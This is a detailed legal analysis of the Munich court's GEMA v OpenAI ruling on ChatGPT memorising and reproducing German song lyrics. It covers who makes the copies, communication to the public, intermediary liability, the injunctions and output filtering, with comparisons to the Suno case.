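OpenAI's remaining defence was that the rights holders had agreed. Under German law, someone who puts a work online for everyone, without restrictions, implicitly consents to the usual ways of using it. The Federal Court of Justice developed this rule for thumbnails in image search. OpenAI said that all nine lyrics had gone online with the rights holders' agreement and without technical protection, and that using such texts to develop language models had been usual since 2018.

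GEMA said it had granted no licences for online use of these lyrics, and it submitted screenshots to show that most of the websites OpenAI named did reserve rights. OpenAI had the burden of proving that the lyrics were freely available. The judges did not need to decide whether they were, because they held that rights holders did not have to expect the training of language models either way, let alone that a model would retain copies of their works. They also distinguished the case from thumbnails, because rights holders may no longer be able to trace the copies that training produces. Accepting implied consent would also have bypassed the limits of the text and data mining exception.

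OpenAI called memorisation a "rare bug" that it was constantly working to fix. This further weakened the defence that songwriters had silently accepted it, since they could hardly have expected it. The judges added about the answers, at paragraph 290, that reproducing a work in response to a simple prompt is not a usual form of use either.

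## Why is OpenAI, and not the user, the one who copies?

LG München I held that OpenAI makes the copies when ChatGPT reproduces lyrics (paragraphs 273 to 279). OpenAI built and runs the system, but it argued that users are responsible as the creators of the output because they prompt it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

### Where the copies arise

The judges agreed with GEMA that ChatGPT's answers create copies in two places (paragraph 274). One is the working memory of the user's device, which has to hold the text to display it. The other is the chat history that OpenAI keeps on its cloud servers for users with an account.

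GEMA has a stronger argument about the copy in the chat history than about the one in working memory, because the chat history lasts. German law has a separate exception for transient copies that form part of a technical process (section 44a), which could plausibly apply to text held briefly in working memory. The conditions are strict, and the judges did not discuss this exception for ChatGPT's answers.

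The location of a copy does not show who made it. The judges held that OpenAI made both copies, although one of them is created on the user's own hardware. German case law also includes the reverse case, where a customer legally makes the copy that is on a company's server.

### Control over the act

German courts use rules from criminal law to decide who is responsible for a copy. These rules distinguish the principal, who commits the act, from the accessory, who helps. The principal controls how the act happens (Tatherrschaft). Someone who lends a burglar a ladder helps with the burglary but does not control it.

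The leading recent case is *Manhattan Bridge* (2024), decided by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH). A seller on an online marketplace advertised a portable television with a picture that included a photograph of the bridge. The seller's upload put a copy on the marketplace's servers, and the photographer sued the marketplace. The court held that the maker of a copy is whoever technically brings about the physical fixation, and that this was not the marketplace. The copyright lawyer Jan Bernd Nordemann explains in Wolters Kluwer's *German news on the EU liability concept for indirect infringers of copyright* that, in the court's view, only the seller had control.

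*Manhattan Bridge* also shows what OpenAI could have gained if the Munich judges had treated it as a mere helper. The marketplace was not liable as an accessory to the copying because it lacked the required intent. German law also has Störerhaftung, a form of liability for people who contribute to an infringement without being principals or accessories. It leads only to an order to stop, not to damages. Even a claim for such an order failed against the marketplace, because the copying had ended before the marketplace learned of it.

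At paragraph 277, the Munich judges gave these reasons for treating OpenAI as the principal:

- OpenAI runs the models.
- The lyrics were among the training data chosen for those models, and the models' training used them.
- OpenAI is responsible for the architecture of the models and for the memorisation.
- The models generated the specific content of the answers and so had a decisive influence on them.

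The users in this case were GEMA's lawyers, who had typed a title and a question. The judges considered that a user who enters such a prompt merely triggers the copying and is not the one who copies. They left open whether the result would be different if a user provokes the output.

OpenAI chose its training data as a collection, and probably nobody there picked out "Männer" individually. OpenAI told the court that its main source, Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, gathers data as broadly as possible without focusing particularly on protected works. This is a weak defence, because someone who photocopies an entire shelf of books copies each of them, whether or not they read the titles.

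The last reason is the most important, and it depends on the finding that the lyrics came from the models. If the text had come from the user or a website, OpenAI would have had much less influence on the content.

When they discussed who makes the copies, the judges did not directly answer OpenAI's objection that an operator cannot predict the output. One answer is that German copyright law does not require fault for an injunction, so GEMA did not have to show that OpenAI expected these particular answers. OpenAI's continuing adjustments to the parameters also suggest that it has more control than the objection implies. These adjustments have not fully prevented the reproduction of training texts, but only OpenAI can make them.

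### The internet radio recorder

OpenAI's best precedent is a Federal Court of Justice ruling of 27 June 2024, four months before *Manhattan Bridge*. It concerned an internet radio recorder, an online service that records songs from web radio stations for its customers. With such a service, the customer makes the recording and the provider only supplies the equipment. The case list in GRUR-Prax's *Inhaltsverzeichnis* (2024), the table of contents of a German law journal, lists the copying as lawful.

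The parallel with ChatGPT is close. The customer of a recorder orders a copy, and software makes it without any employee of the provider stepping in. The provider does not know in advance what each customer will want. If that customer is the one who makes the copy, OpenAI can argue that a person who orders lyrics from ChatGPT is too.

An older case about an online video recorder helps OpenAI even more. Before the case reached the Federal Court of Justice in 2013, the appeal court had concluded that the customer made the copy, because a customer who programs a recording triggers a fully automated process. The Munich judges made nearly the same observation about prompts but drew the opposite conclusion, so triggering an automated process cannot explain why the two courts disagreed.

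The judges reply briefly that OpenAI's models are not recording devices (paragraph 278). GEMA's point that a recorder is neutral about content explains this more fully. A recorder holds no songs until a customer orders one. The song then comes from a radio station, and the recorder's provider has no influence on the song's words or music. ChatGPT's answers, by contrast, came from models that had already memorised the lyrics in training.

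The judges distinguished OpenAI from sales platforms for a similar reason. A marketplace operator is not responsible for what sellers put in their listings, whereas OpenAI largely determines the content of its models. In *Manhattan Bridge*, the television seller supplied the photograph to the marketplace, but GEMA's lawyers did not supply the lyrics to ChatGPT.

This distinction works well for the nine answers, but it would be less clear if ChatGPT had found the lyrics a user requested on a website and displayed them. The protected text would then have come from a third party, as it does with a radio recorder, rather than from what the model had memorised. OpenAI would still have built the software that chose the website, so the user might not be the maker in that case either. But the judges would have needed different reasons, since most of the facts they relied on concern training.

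### Does a user who names a song choose the work?

A user who asks for the lyrics of "Bochum" knows exactly which work they want, and ChatGPT would not output the lyrics without that request. It is fair to ask why the user's choice has so little effect on who is treated as making the copy.

ChatGPT resembles a copy shop that copies books from its own shelf, provided one accepts that the models contained the lyrics. If a customer brings in a book and copies it on the shop's machine, the customer makes the copy and the shop provides the equipment. If the customer instead names a book and the shop copies it from its own shelf, most people would say that the shop made the copy. The customer chose the title in both cases, but in the second the shop had the text and produced the copy from it.

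The Munich court (LG München I) considered a similar situation in *Urheberrechtsverletzung durch Webradio-Recherche* (2019), roughly "copyright infringement through web radio research". Customers named songs, and a service searched web radio programmes for them and saved them to cloud storage for the customer. The court held that the service made the copies, even though the customers had asked for those songs. The ruling is of limited use to GEMA today because it predates the Federal Court of Justice's 2024 decision in favour of the customer, but it shows that German judges have not always equated choosing a work with copying it.

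In July 2026, the same court decided a case in which the users had supplied far more. GEMA had sued the American company behind Suno, an AI song generator. Employees of GEMA and its lawyers had entered each song's title and full original lyrics, along with a musical style such as "70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk" for "Daddy Cool". LG München I (2026) still ordered the company to stop reproducing altered versions of the songs in Suno's outputs. The lawsuit concerned the music, and the users had given no instructions on melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement.

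The cases line up as follows:

| Service | What the customer or user supplied | Source of the protected content in dispute | Maker of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web radio search, 2019 | A request for a song | Radio programmes searched by the service | The service |
| Internet radio recorder, 2024 | An order for a recording | A radio station | The customer |
| Online marketplace, 2024 | The picture itself | The seller | The seller |
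| ChatGPT, 2025 | A title and a question | A model trained on the lyrics | OpenAI |
| Suno, 2026 | Lyrics, title and style | A model trained on the music | Suno's operator |

The results match who supplied the content better than who chose the work, although the pair at the top is difficult. They suggest that the Munich judges put slightly too much emphasis on how simple the prompts were. The customer of a radio recorder also supplies no lyrics or melody, yet is the maker of the copy. A short prompt shows that the text did not come from the user. To distinguish ChatGPT from a recorder, the judges also needed the finding that the text came from OpenAI's model.

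OpenAI's argument that the user does the copying is strongest when the user supplies more than a song's title. A person who gives ChatGPT several lines of a song and tells it to continue has contributed some of the protected text and narrowed down what should follow. With enough such input, a court could conclude that control has passed to the user, but the questions in GEMA's exhibit provided far less.

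### The private-copying exception

Who makes the copy matters because some copies are lawful for a private person but unlawful for a company. Section 53 of the German Copyright Act, based on Article 5(2)(b) of the InfoSoc Directive, allows a natural person to copy a work for private, non-commercial use.

A father might ask ChatGPT for the words of "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" to sing with his children. If he is the one who makes the copies, he can rely on the private copying exception in section 53. OpenAI could then hardly be an accessory to unlawful copying, because the copying would be lawful. GEMA would have only its claim that OpenAI makes the lyrics available to the public, which section 53 does not excuse.

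The private copying exception could also cover lyrics in the chat history. The Bavarian Supreme Court held that it applies to copies on a cloud server if a user living in Germany initiates them (BayObLG 2024). The court also held that cloud providers do not owe the levy that manufacturers, importers and dealers of storage media must pay under German law as compensation for private copying. On that reasoning, songwriters could not claim this levy from OpenAI for lyrics in its users' chat histories.

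If the user were the one who made the copy, the result would also depend on who typed the question. GEMA pointed out that businesses cannot invoke the exception. An events agency that asked for the same Christmas song as the father would therefore infringe copyright, even though ChatGPT gave them both the same answer.

OpenAI's companies cannot use the private-use exception themselves because they are not natural persons. The judges added at paragraph 289 that the scale and intensity of OpenAI's copying do not fit the reasons for favouring private use. The evidence for this second point is thinner, since the judgment gives no figure for how often ordinary users receive lyrics, but the outcome does not depend on that point.

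The exception in section 53 does not apply if the source of the copy is obviously unlawful, a limit the judges did not discuss. They held that the lyrics inside the models were unlawful copies, so even the father might lose his defence if their unlawfulness is now obvious to users. It probably was not obvious in November 2025, and an appeal could still change the judges' finding.

The other detail, which favours OpenAI, is that a private person may have someone else make the copy for free. Because OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT, it could try to present itself as the unpaid helper of a private user. In the 2019 web radio case, LG München I considered this rule and refused to attribute the service's copies to its customers. The argument would be harder still to make for paid subscriptions, which GEMA's lawyers needed to set up their custom agents. EU case law also limits how far a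 commercial provider can avoid liability by pointing to its customers, and the Munich judges based a second line of reasoning on it.

### Would EU law lead to a different answer?

Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive fully harmonises the reproduction right, so it protects the same acts in every EU country. It is a little odd, then, that German courts use a concept from German criminal law to decide who has infringed it. The Federal Court of Justice accepted the use of that concept in *Manhattan Bridge*. It applied the EU rules on platforms to the marketplace's role in showing the photograph to the public, but held that those rules do not cover the copy on the server.

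Nordemann's article for Wolters Kluwer calls that part of the ruling a step back. He argues that harmonisation is incomplete until liability rules are harmonised too, and that a common approach to reproduction would allow uniform EU rules for AI output. He acknowledges that Advocate General Szpunar, in a case brought by Sony, had reached a conclusion similar to the German court's.

The Munich judges anticipated this criticism and wrote at paragraph 279 that OpenAI would still be the maker even if EU law governed the question. They relied on *Ocilion*, a 2023 CJEU ruling on a recording service for internet television. The service stored a programme once and let every customer who had ordered it watch the same recording. The CJEU asked whether the provider had given an indefinite number of people access to a copy of a protected work for commercial purposes, and refused to apply the private-copying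 exception.

This approach openly relies on a value judgment. A court considers the nature of the provider's business as well as who triggers the copying. The judges found that OpenAI gives many different users access to the lyrics in response to simple prompts and so makes copies on a considerable scale.

*Ocilion* supports the result but does not settle it. As the judges noted, the CJEU has considered who makes a copy only when deciding whether the private-copying exception applies. It has not laid down a general rule. The comparison is also closest if the lyrics in the model count as a copy, because a single copy then serves many users, much as the shared recording did in *Ocilion*. If an appeal court decides that the parameters are not a copy, only the new text generated separately for each user remains, and the resemblance weakens. OpenAI could then argue that it is closer to the provider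 of the radio recorder.

### The debate among scholars

The judges took much of their thinking about responsibility from an article by Baumann, Nordemann and Pukas, published in the German journal GRUR earlier in 2025. They cited it for the view that infringing outputs have systemic causes, and that the content is attributable to the operator when a prompt is open and specifies nothing. This citation appears in the section of the judgment on making the lyrics available (paragraph 263), but the judges used the same facts to find that OpenAI controlled the copying. They cited the article again when considering whether EU law should decide who makes a copy.

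Since the ruling, academics have argued mainly about the copies inside the models. In *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the law professor Förster (2026) summarises the court's position on the outputs as being that OpenAI has control because it determines the memorisation, while users merely trigger the copying. Among the reactions he surveys, Hofmann finds the court's view of the models convincing at its core, and Peukert rejects it. Förster lists no critic who directly attacks the finding that OpenAI makes the output copies.

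Some of Peukert's objections still bear on that finding. He argues that the parameters do not represent any particular work and that an output is not fixed before the system generates it. He also argues that the court artificially split a single process, from prompt to answer, into one copy in the model and another in the output. If he is right, nothing resembling the lyrics exists until a user asks, and the user's request seems more important than the court allowed. The comparison with a shop that copies from its own shelf would also fail, because the model would not already contain the lyrics.

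Peukert's argument does not necessarily make the user the maker of the copy. If the prompt and the answer form a single event, the user still contributes a title, and nearly everything else happens on OpenAI's servers, in software that OpenAI designed. The argument would remove memorisation, as the court understood it, from the reasons listed at paragraph 277. OpenAI would still be the company that trained the models on these lyrics and runs the system that produced the words.

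## Why does ChatGPT count as making the lyrics available to the public?

LG München I held that OpenAI also infringed copyright by making the lyrics available to the public in the same nine answers (paragraphs 258 to 272). The private-copying exception does not excuse this, and the court held that the exceptions for text and data mining do not either (paragraph 283). OpenAI would therefore have lost the dispute about the answers even if the court had decided that users make the copies.

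The judges also used a different legal test here. For the copies, they asked who had control over the act, as German case law requires. But EU law defines the right to make works available for every member state, so on this question they followed the CJEU, which treats making available as one form of a broader right, communication to the public. GEMA had to show an act of communication and a public, which had to be a new public if the lyrics were already lawfully online. It also had to show that people could access the lyrics from a place and at a time of their own choosing.

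### The four elements

The possibility of access is enough for an act of communication. The judges took this rule from a 2018 CJEU decision about a photograph of Córdoba that a German school had put on its website. In their view, OpenAI gave the public access to the memorised lyrics just by running the models and the chatbot (paragraph 261). On this reasoning, the infringement began when OpenAI put online a model that had memorised the lyrics, before GEMA's lawyers or anyone else asked about "Männer". The judges therefore did not need to know how many ordinary users had received lyrics.

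The court also found that the answers themselves were an act of communication (paragraph 263). The distinction made little difference, because a single order covers both acts. In its lawsuit over the song generator Suno, GEMA claimed the two acts separately, and LG München I (2026) granted both claims. Suno's operator had infringed by offering the generator, and again through the songs the generator produced. The judges wrote that the first infringement was complete once the operator gave users online access (paragraph 377).

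The second element, a public, means an indeterminate and fairly large number of people. A court counts everyone who could have access, whether at the same time or one after another. These criteria come from a 2024 CJEU ruling in a different GEMA case, about an apartment building whose operator supplied tenants with televisions. ChatGPT easily meets them because anyone with an internet connection could use it for free, and to a limited extent without registering.

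It is harder to say whether this public was new. The CJEU concluded in 2014 that a link to a freely accessible page needs no permission because it reaches nobody new. A rights holder who puts a work online for everyone has already agreed to an audience of internet users. The judges in GEMA v OpenAI again left open whether the rights holders had agreed to the nine lyrics being online. Even if they had, the judges wrote, posting a work on another website without consent reaches a new public, and using it in a language model does so all the more (paragraph 270).

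They did not explain why it is all the more true, but the Córdoba case suggests a reason. The photographer had allowed a travel website to show his picture, and a pupil copied it from there for a presentation that the school then published. If the photographer had taken the picture off the travel website, a link to it would have stopped working, but the school's copy would have stayed online. The CJEU did not want authors to lose that control. Authors have even less control over lyrics in a language model. Herbert Grönemeyer could persuade every website to delete "Bochum" and ChatGPT might still reproduce it. OpenAI told the court that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn a particular text.

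The judges dealt with the fourth element in two short paragraphs, reasoning that people can use ChatGPT anywhere and at any hour, so they can call up the lyrics when and where they like. This reasoning holds for access to ChatGPT itself, but less obviously for access to a particular text, which it may or may not produce.

The article *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) likewise argues that AI outputs may infringe the right of communication to the public, especially when a public interface provides them. It raises particular concern about outputs that recognisably reproduce a work or replace it, but acknowledges that replacement is not a formal condition of infringement. GEMA's argument that ChatGPT users no longer need to visit the original website is therefore more relevant to the economic harm than to any of the four elements. The CJEU has not yet ruled on chatbots,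 but *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) examines the same right in a pending case about Google's Gemini.

### Direct infringer or intermediary?

OpenAI wanted the same limits on its liability that courts had developed for search engines and platforms.

The Federal Court of Justice decided in 2017 that an image search may show pictures that somebody else posted unlawfully, unless its operator knew or should have known that the posting was unlawful. The operator does not have to check every picture beforehand, because the internet would hardly be usable without search engines.

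For platforms, the leading case is *YouTube and Cyando*, which the CJEU decided in 2021. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users had uploaded, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, the operator of a file-hosting service, over medical textbooks. The CJEU held that the operator of such a platform communicates the works itself only if it does more than provide the platform. This is the case, for example, if the operator:

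- knows that a specific work is on the platform illegally and does not promptly delete or block it;
- knows or should know in general that users share protected works illegally, and does not take the technical measures one can expect of a reasonably diligent operator;
- helps to select the illegal content, offers tools specifically meant for illegal sharing, or knowingly promotes such sharing.

The Munich judges refused to apply these conditions to OpenAI because they regarded it as a direct infringer. In their view, OpenAI does more than provide infrastructure that others use to communicate the lyrics, because it is responsible for what its models contain and simple prompts are enough to bring that content out (paragraph 264). The judges also objected that OpenAI was invoking the conditions to escape liability for its own infringement, whereas the CJEU uses them to extend liability to companies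 that only contribute to someone else's.

Another argument, which the judges did not make, supports their conclusion. Every YouTube video has an uploader who communicated it to the public and whom the rights holder can sue. ChatGPT has no obvious equivalent. The person who types the question is the audience and doesn't give anyone else access to the lyrics. The websites in the training data published the lyrics on their own pages, not in ChatGPT. If OpenAI were only an intermediary, it would be hard to say for whom it was acting, and the lyrics could reach millions of people without anyone having communicated them to the public.

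The comparison with YouTube does work for one feature of ChatGPT: OpenAI provides public links to users' chats, which search engines can index (paragraph 10). A user who publishes a link to a chat containing the lyrics of "Junge" lets strangers read them, much as an uploader does, while OpenAI hosts the page, so the conditions from *YouTube and Cyando* would make sense there. But GEMA's case concerned ChatGPT's answers, and the judges did not rely on the links when they found that OpenAI had made the lyrics available.

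In a related defence, Suno's operator relied on Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law that shields hosting services from liability for information their users provide. LG München I replied that the songs were the operator's own information, because its model had generated them and the prompts had not dictated the music (paragraph 410). The same reasoning would probably defeat this defence if OpenAI raised it.

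It is still unclear how far the platform conditions apply to other services. The BGH (2025) has asked the CJEU whether they also cover content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites on servers near users so that pages load faster. If they do not, the BGH wants to know which conditions apply instead. A reply that favours the networks would give OpenAI something to cite on appeal, but it would not settle the matter. A content delivery network passes on its customers' content, while the Munich judges found that the lyrics came from OpenAI's own models.

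### Would OpenAI be liable as an intermediary too?

The judges added that OpenAI would have infringed even under the stricter conditions for intermediaries (paragraph 265). They gave these reasons:

- **Central role:** The lyrics are accessible only because the models memorised them, and OpenAI controls the models and their training. ChatGPT is also easy to use, since people can type a request without searching through folders or menus.
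- **Knowledge:** OpenAI had known since at least 2021 that its models memorise training data.
- **Profit:** OpenAI runs the service commercially.

This part of the reasoning is weaker than the finding that OpenAI infringed directly. In *YouTube and Cyando*, the CJEU accepted that platforms play an indispensable role, but it held that this role and a profit motive were not enough to make them responsible. The operator also had to act deliberately. The judges in *GEMA v OpenAI* inferred this from OpenAI's general knowledge of memorisation. Under the CJEU's test, such knowledge counts against a platform if it has not taken suitable precautions. OpenAI told the court that it takes many measures to keep its models from repeating training texts, but the judges did not discuss here whether those measures were good enough.

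GEMA could fill part of this gap with its warning letter, which told OpenAI about the alleged infringements. OpenAI kept model 4 in its German service for nearly six months after that. If the model was still giving out the lyrics then, OpenAI was much like a platform that leaves a reported file online. An appeal court could therefore treat OpenAI as an intermediary and still find an infringement after the letter, though an infringement before it would be more doubtful.

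### What the scholars argue

The judges attributed the content of ChatGPT's answers to OpenAI as the system's operator, drawing on an article by Baumann, Nordemann and Pukas in GRUR (2025). They reasoned at paragraph 263 that ChatGPT produces song lyrics because of how OpenAI built and trained it, not because of anything peculiar to one user's request. The user's open prompt specified none of the content, so the judges concluded that they could not assign the infringement to the user.

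The judges accepted that responsibility may shift when a user steers ChatGPT, for example with a long riddle whose solution is a song lyric. OpenAI's design helps to explain that output too, so the design alone is not enough to show that OpenAI is responsible. The argument also relies on the prompts being open, and how far it reaches depends on what counts as an open prompt.

The Suno ruling cites the same article and takes a broad view of which prompts count as open. The judges called GEMA's prompts simple and open even though they contained complete lyrics and GEMA had entered each one between 4 and 176 times. They reasoned that repeating a prompt does not steer the output, because each attempt draws on the same probabilities if neither the prompt nor the model's parameters change (paragraph 390). Repetition gives the user more chances of a match without making any single attempt more likely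 to succeed. This reasoning also answers much of OpenAI's complaint that GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times.

The opposing argument is that people use ChatGPT for many things, such as explaining tax forms, writing computer code and suggesting recipes, and song lyrics are a small by-product. Its operator cannot read every answer before it appears, just as YouTube cannot watch every video before it goes online. On this view, it would be fairer to make the operator responsible once it knows about a particular infringement. A rights holder or a trusted third party would report that the chatbot gives out a certain work, and the operator would have to block that work. Only services with a higher risk of infringement might have to look for infringements themselves. Companies that only supply models to other businesses, or release them openly, would not have to look for infringements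 or filter outputs.

A notice system would be practical, and OpenAI could comply by filtering ChatGPT's answers. But scholars have offered these ideas as proposals for what the law should be, and the Munich judges had to apply the law as it stood. OpenAI also differs from a platform like YouTube, which does not choose what its users upload, because OpenAI assembled the training data from which its models memorised the lyrics. Under a notice system, songwriters would also have to find infringements themselves, although they cannot see what a model contains and would have to test each new version.

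The distinction between supplying a model and running a chatbot would not help OpenAI, which does both, but it matters more for other companies. Suppose an online shop builds a customer-service chatbot on GPT-4o, and a customer gets it to recite "Atemlos". The shop has opened access to the lyrics, which is one of the reasons the judges gave for holding OpenAI liable. But it did not choose the training data or design the model, so most of the judges' other reasons would not apply, and it has a much better claim than OpenAI to be treated as an intermediary.

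### Is one person a public?

ChatGPT writes each answer for the person who asked, and normally nobody else sees it. An answer therefore looks more like a private letter than a publication.

The right to make works available is meant to cover transmissions to one person at a time. A streaming service sends a film only to the viewer who starts it, but the film is available to the public because anyone else could start it too. The judges therefore counted everyone who can use ChatGPT, not just those who see a particular answer. The CJEU reasoned similarly about hotel room televisions in 2006, when it took into account all the guests who stay in the rooms one after another. In the Suno case, the Munich judges stated expressly that a work does not have to reach several listeners at once (paragraph 386).

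OpenAI has a better argument in German case law than the private letter. In 2009, the Federal Court of Justice held that an online video recorder did not make recorded programmes available to the public, because each customer could open only the recordings made for that customer. OpenAI could argue that the same is true of its answers, because if two people ask for the lyrics of "Es schneit", ChatGPT generates two separate texts and neither person can access the other's.

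As with the radio recorder, the difference is that the video recorder was empty until a customer placed an order, whereas every ChatGPT user had access to the same models with the same memorised lyrics. The video recorder is a closer match for anyone who, like Peukert, rejects the finding of memorisation. Even then, OpenAI would be offering everyone a service that produces the lyrics on request, which seems closer to a streaming catalogue than to a private archive.

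In the Suno case, the judges considered how reliable such access has to be. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times and chose the song that showed the infringement most clearly. The judges said there would still be a public even if only one attempt in 176 produced an essentially similar song, because Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month (paragraph 394). If each visitor had entered the prompt once, about 12,500 would have received such a song. Very few of them will have entered the song's lyrics, so the judges' reasoning works only because the law counts the people who could obtain the work, however few of them try.

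### What if the text differs from anything held ready?

OpenAI also objected that it held no version of the lyrics ready for users to retrieve, and that because ChatGPT's output is partly random, the text a user received might not match whatever was in the model. The mistakes in GEMA's exhibits seemed to support this.

The judges answered both points at paragraph 262. Communicating a work to the public means using it in a non-physical form, so OpenAI could do it without holding a physical copy. The possibility of access is enough, so it does not matter whether the output differs from what is in the model. The judges added that the nine answers were in any case too close to the originals to escape copyright.

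The last of these replies is the most convincing. People must still be able to access the *work* itself. If ChatGPT had responded to every request for "36 Grad" with an invented song, OpenAI would not have made "36 Grad" available, however many people could have asked for it. It matters that ChatGPT reproduced the real chorus. The judges' general statement that differences are irrelevant holds only for texts in which the original is still recognisable.

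The reply about physical copies seems right for the broader right of communication to the public, since a live broadcast communicates a concert even if nobody records it. It is less certain to be right for making available, which lawyers usually explain with examples such as a film stored on a server for users to retrieve. The judges cited no authority on this point. They also described the lyrics to which OpenAI had opened access as memorised in the models, so on their account something was stored, even if the law did not require it.

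The Suno ruling suggests that the judges may have reconsidered which right applies. GEMA had again relied mainly on section 19a, the German provision on making works available to the public, and alternatively on the general right of communication to the public in section 15(2). This time the judges applied the general right, both to the offer of the generator and to the songs it produced. They did not explain the change when they analysed that right (paragraphs 369 to 395). One possible explanation is that section 19a requires that people can reach a work at a time of their choice. A listener can use the generator at any time, but might need 176 attempts to get a recognisable version of "Atemlos", and so cannot count on hearing the song.

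OpenAI could make the same argument about ChatGPT, particularly for lyrics that it reproduces only occasionally, but this would probably not help it much. In this case too, GEMA pleaded the general right under section 15(2) as an alternative (paragraph 62), and that right applies whether or not users can choose when and where to access the lyrics. An appeal court that considers section 19a the wrong provision could therefore still forbid the same answers under section 15(2). To avoid liability for communicating the lyrics, OpenAI would have to show either that it performs no act of communication, or that it is only an intermediary and does not meet the extra conditions for intermediaries to be liable.

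## What must OpenAI do under the judgment, and can it?

LG München I issued two separate bans. Without GEMA's consent, OpenAI may not copy the nine lyrics in its language models, and it may not copy them or make them available in a chatbot's answers. Keeping the lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers does not necessarily remove them from the models, so it may not satisfy the first ban.

### The orders

The first ban forbids OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics, in whole or in part, in language models "as happened" in models 4 and 4o. The second refers in the same way to the nine chats in GEMA's main exhibit and also covers altered versions of the lyrics. OpenAI also may not have anyone else do these things, so it could not avoid the bans by paying another company to run the models.

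The court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months for each breach, but only if the company was at fault. Under German law, the fines go to the state, not to the claimant, and the company's managers would serve any detention.

OpenAI must also give GEMA an ordered account of how often and how extensively it used the lyrics, and of the revenue from that use, starting from the date when each company began offering ChatGPT in Europe. OpenAI objected that it could not tell "number" from "extent" or identify the revenue. GEMA explained that "extent" meant how much of each text OpenAI had used. LG München I accepted this and took revenue to mean everything the companies had earned (paragraph 139).

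This account will be hard to compile. To count the answers, OpenAI would presumably have to search its users' stored chats for the lyrics, and it keeps a chat history only for registered users. OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT, not lyrics, so there is no obvious way to work out how much income came from these nine songs. The judges saw no reason to think the work would be excessive, and they considered the information necessary for calculating damages. It might also show how often ordinary users receive the lyrics, which GEMA's tests could not establish.

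Once the judgment is final, GEMA has six weeks to publish the orders against OpenAI in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper, at OpenAI's expense. The court specified a quarter-page notice on page 3 of the weekend business section. OpenAI argued that GEMA had no legitimate interest in publication. The judges replied at paragraph 296 that the legal question concerns every author whose work has gone into training a model, and that OpenAI had not identified any disproportionate harm from it.

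The remaining orders against OpenAI concern money: damages, legal fees and the costs of the case.

### The claim over false attribution

GEMA also asked the court to bar OpenAI from presenting the altered lyrics as the songwriters' own work. It argued that people use ChatGPT as a source of knowledge, so they would believe Reinhard Mey or Rolf Zuckowski had written the invented verses. Users can also share a chat through a public link, which could spread the error.

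The claim failed on the facts for two songs because ChatGPT had credited them to the bands that perform them, "36 Grad" to 2raumwohnung and "Junge" to Die Ärzte, rather than to the lyricists named in GEMA's claim.

For the other seven, the judges distinguished two kinds of false attribution (paragraph 305). If somebody signs a forged painting with a famous artist's name, the general right of personality can protect the artist. If somebody alters a painting that the artist did make, the artist has to rely instead on section 14 of the German Copyright Act, which protects works against distortion. The judges put ChatGPT's answers in the second group because the answers were altered versions of the lyricists' own songs.

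They added that the attribution affected only the lyricists' professional lives, where the right of personality is weaker and protects only against serious consequences, such as stigma or social exclusion. The law firm MME (2026) likewise attributes the dismissal to the lack of a serious infringement.

As a fallback, GEMA invoked the author's right to decide how a work carries the author's name. The judges saw no need for a separate order on this basis, because OpenAI may not show the altered lyrics at all, with or without a name. Such an order is useful when an author must accept, or wants to accept, an altered version but does not want to be named. The judges also did not decide whether the answers distorted the lyrics under section 14, because GEMA had already obtained its ban.

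The dismissal therefore does GEMA little harm as long as the output ban stands. If an appeal court decided that an answer was too far from the original to infringe copyright, the question of attribution would matter again, because a text that no longer counts as a version of the lyricist's song looks more like the forged painting.

### Do the bans cover newer models?

OpenAI withdrew model 4 from the German service before the hearing, but a ban was still necessary. German law presumes that a company that infringes once will do so again. The company can remove this presumption only by making a serious, unconditional promise, with no time limit, to stop and to pay a penalty for any breach. OpenAI made no such promise (paragraph 221).

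German injunctions also cover acts that differ in detail from the original act but share the features that made it unlawful. Lawyers call this the core theory (Kerntheorie). Without it, a magazine ordered not to print a photograph could crop the edges and print it again.

The core of the infringement behind the first ban is that a language model contains the nine lyrics in reproducible form, regardless of its version. A later model that has memorised "Bochum" would therefore almost certainly fall under the ban, even though the order mentions only models 4 and 4o.

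OpenAI complained that terms such as "in part" and "altered versions" were too vague. The judges replied that GEMA could not list every conceivable use in advance and should not have to bring a new lawsuit over each one. They said OpenAI could be expected to work out from the examples whether another act was forbidden (paragraphs 135 and 136).

Whether a later model contains the lyrics is a separate question of fact. The judgment mentions that OpenAI presented model 5 in August 2025 but does not find that this model infringes. The parties disagreed about newer versions at the hearing. If GEMA thinks a newer model breaches the ban, it can apply for a fine without suing again. LG München I would also decide that application, and GEMA would have to prove the breach.

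Both bans cover only the nine lyrics on an attached list. GEMA would need another lawsuit, or OpenAI's agreement, to stop ChatGPT from giving out the lyrics of another song. OpenAI may not want to wait for a lawsuit, since the court's reasoning would probably apply to that song too.

It is less clear whether the output ban applies if ChatGPT finds "Junge" on a lyrics website and copies it from there. The order refers generally to a chatbot's answers, which favours GEMA. But in the nine chats the lyrics came from the models, and the judges relied heavily on this when they held OpenAI responsible. OpenAI could argue that an answer based on a web search differs at its core from the answers in those chats.

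### Would an output filter be enough?

An output filter compares an answer with a list of protected texts before the user sees it, and blocks the answer if it finds a match. Both parties accepted that no known method guarantees that a model will never reproduce training text (paragraph 25). Recognising nine known songs is much easier, and GEMA attached their full lyrics to its lawsuit.

OpenAI would still have to decide how long a match must be to trigger the filter. The judges held that 15 words of "Männer" were enough to infringe. A filter that ignored anything under 50 tokens, the length researchers usually require as proof of memorisation, would probably let those lines through. But a filter that reacted to two or three words would block ordinary German such as "es schneit" ("it is snowing") or "über den Wolken" ("above the clouds"), which could appear in any text about flying. OpenAI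 could reduce this problem by also checking whether the user has asked for a song.

An exact comparison may miss altered lyrics, such as a verse in which ChatGPT has changed every third word, but the order still covers them as long as original elements of the song remain recognisable. OpenAI would need a filter that also detects close similarity, and such a filter will sometimes block harmless answers.

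The filter probably does not have to be perfect. A fine requires fault, so OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it did everything it reasonably could to prevent the breach. The judges also accepted that responsibility may pass to a user who provokes an output, as with OpenAI's riddle about "Atemlos", so such an output might not breach the ban.

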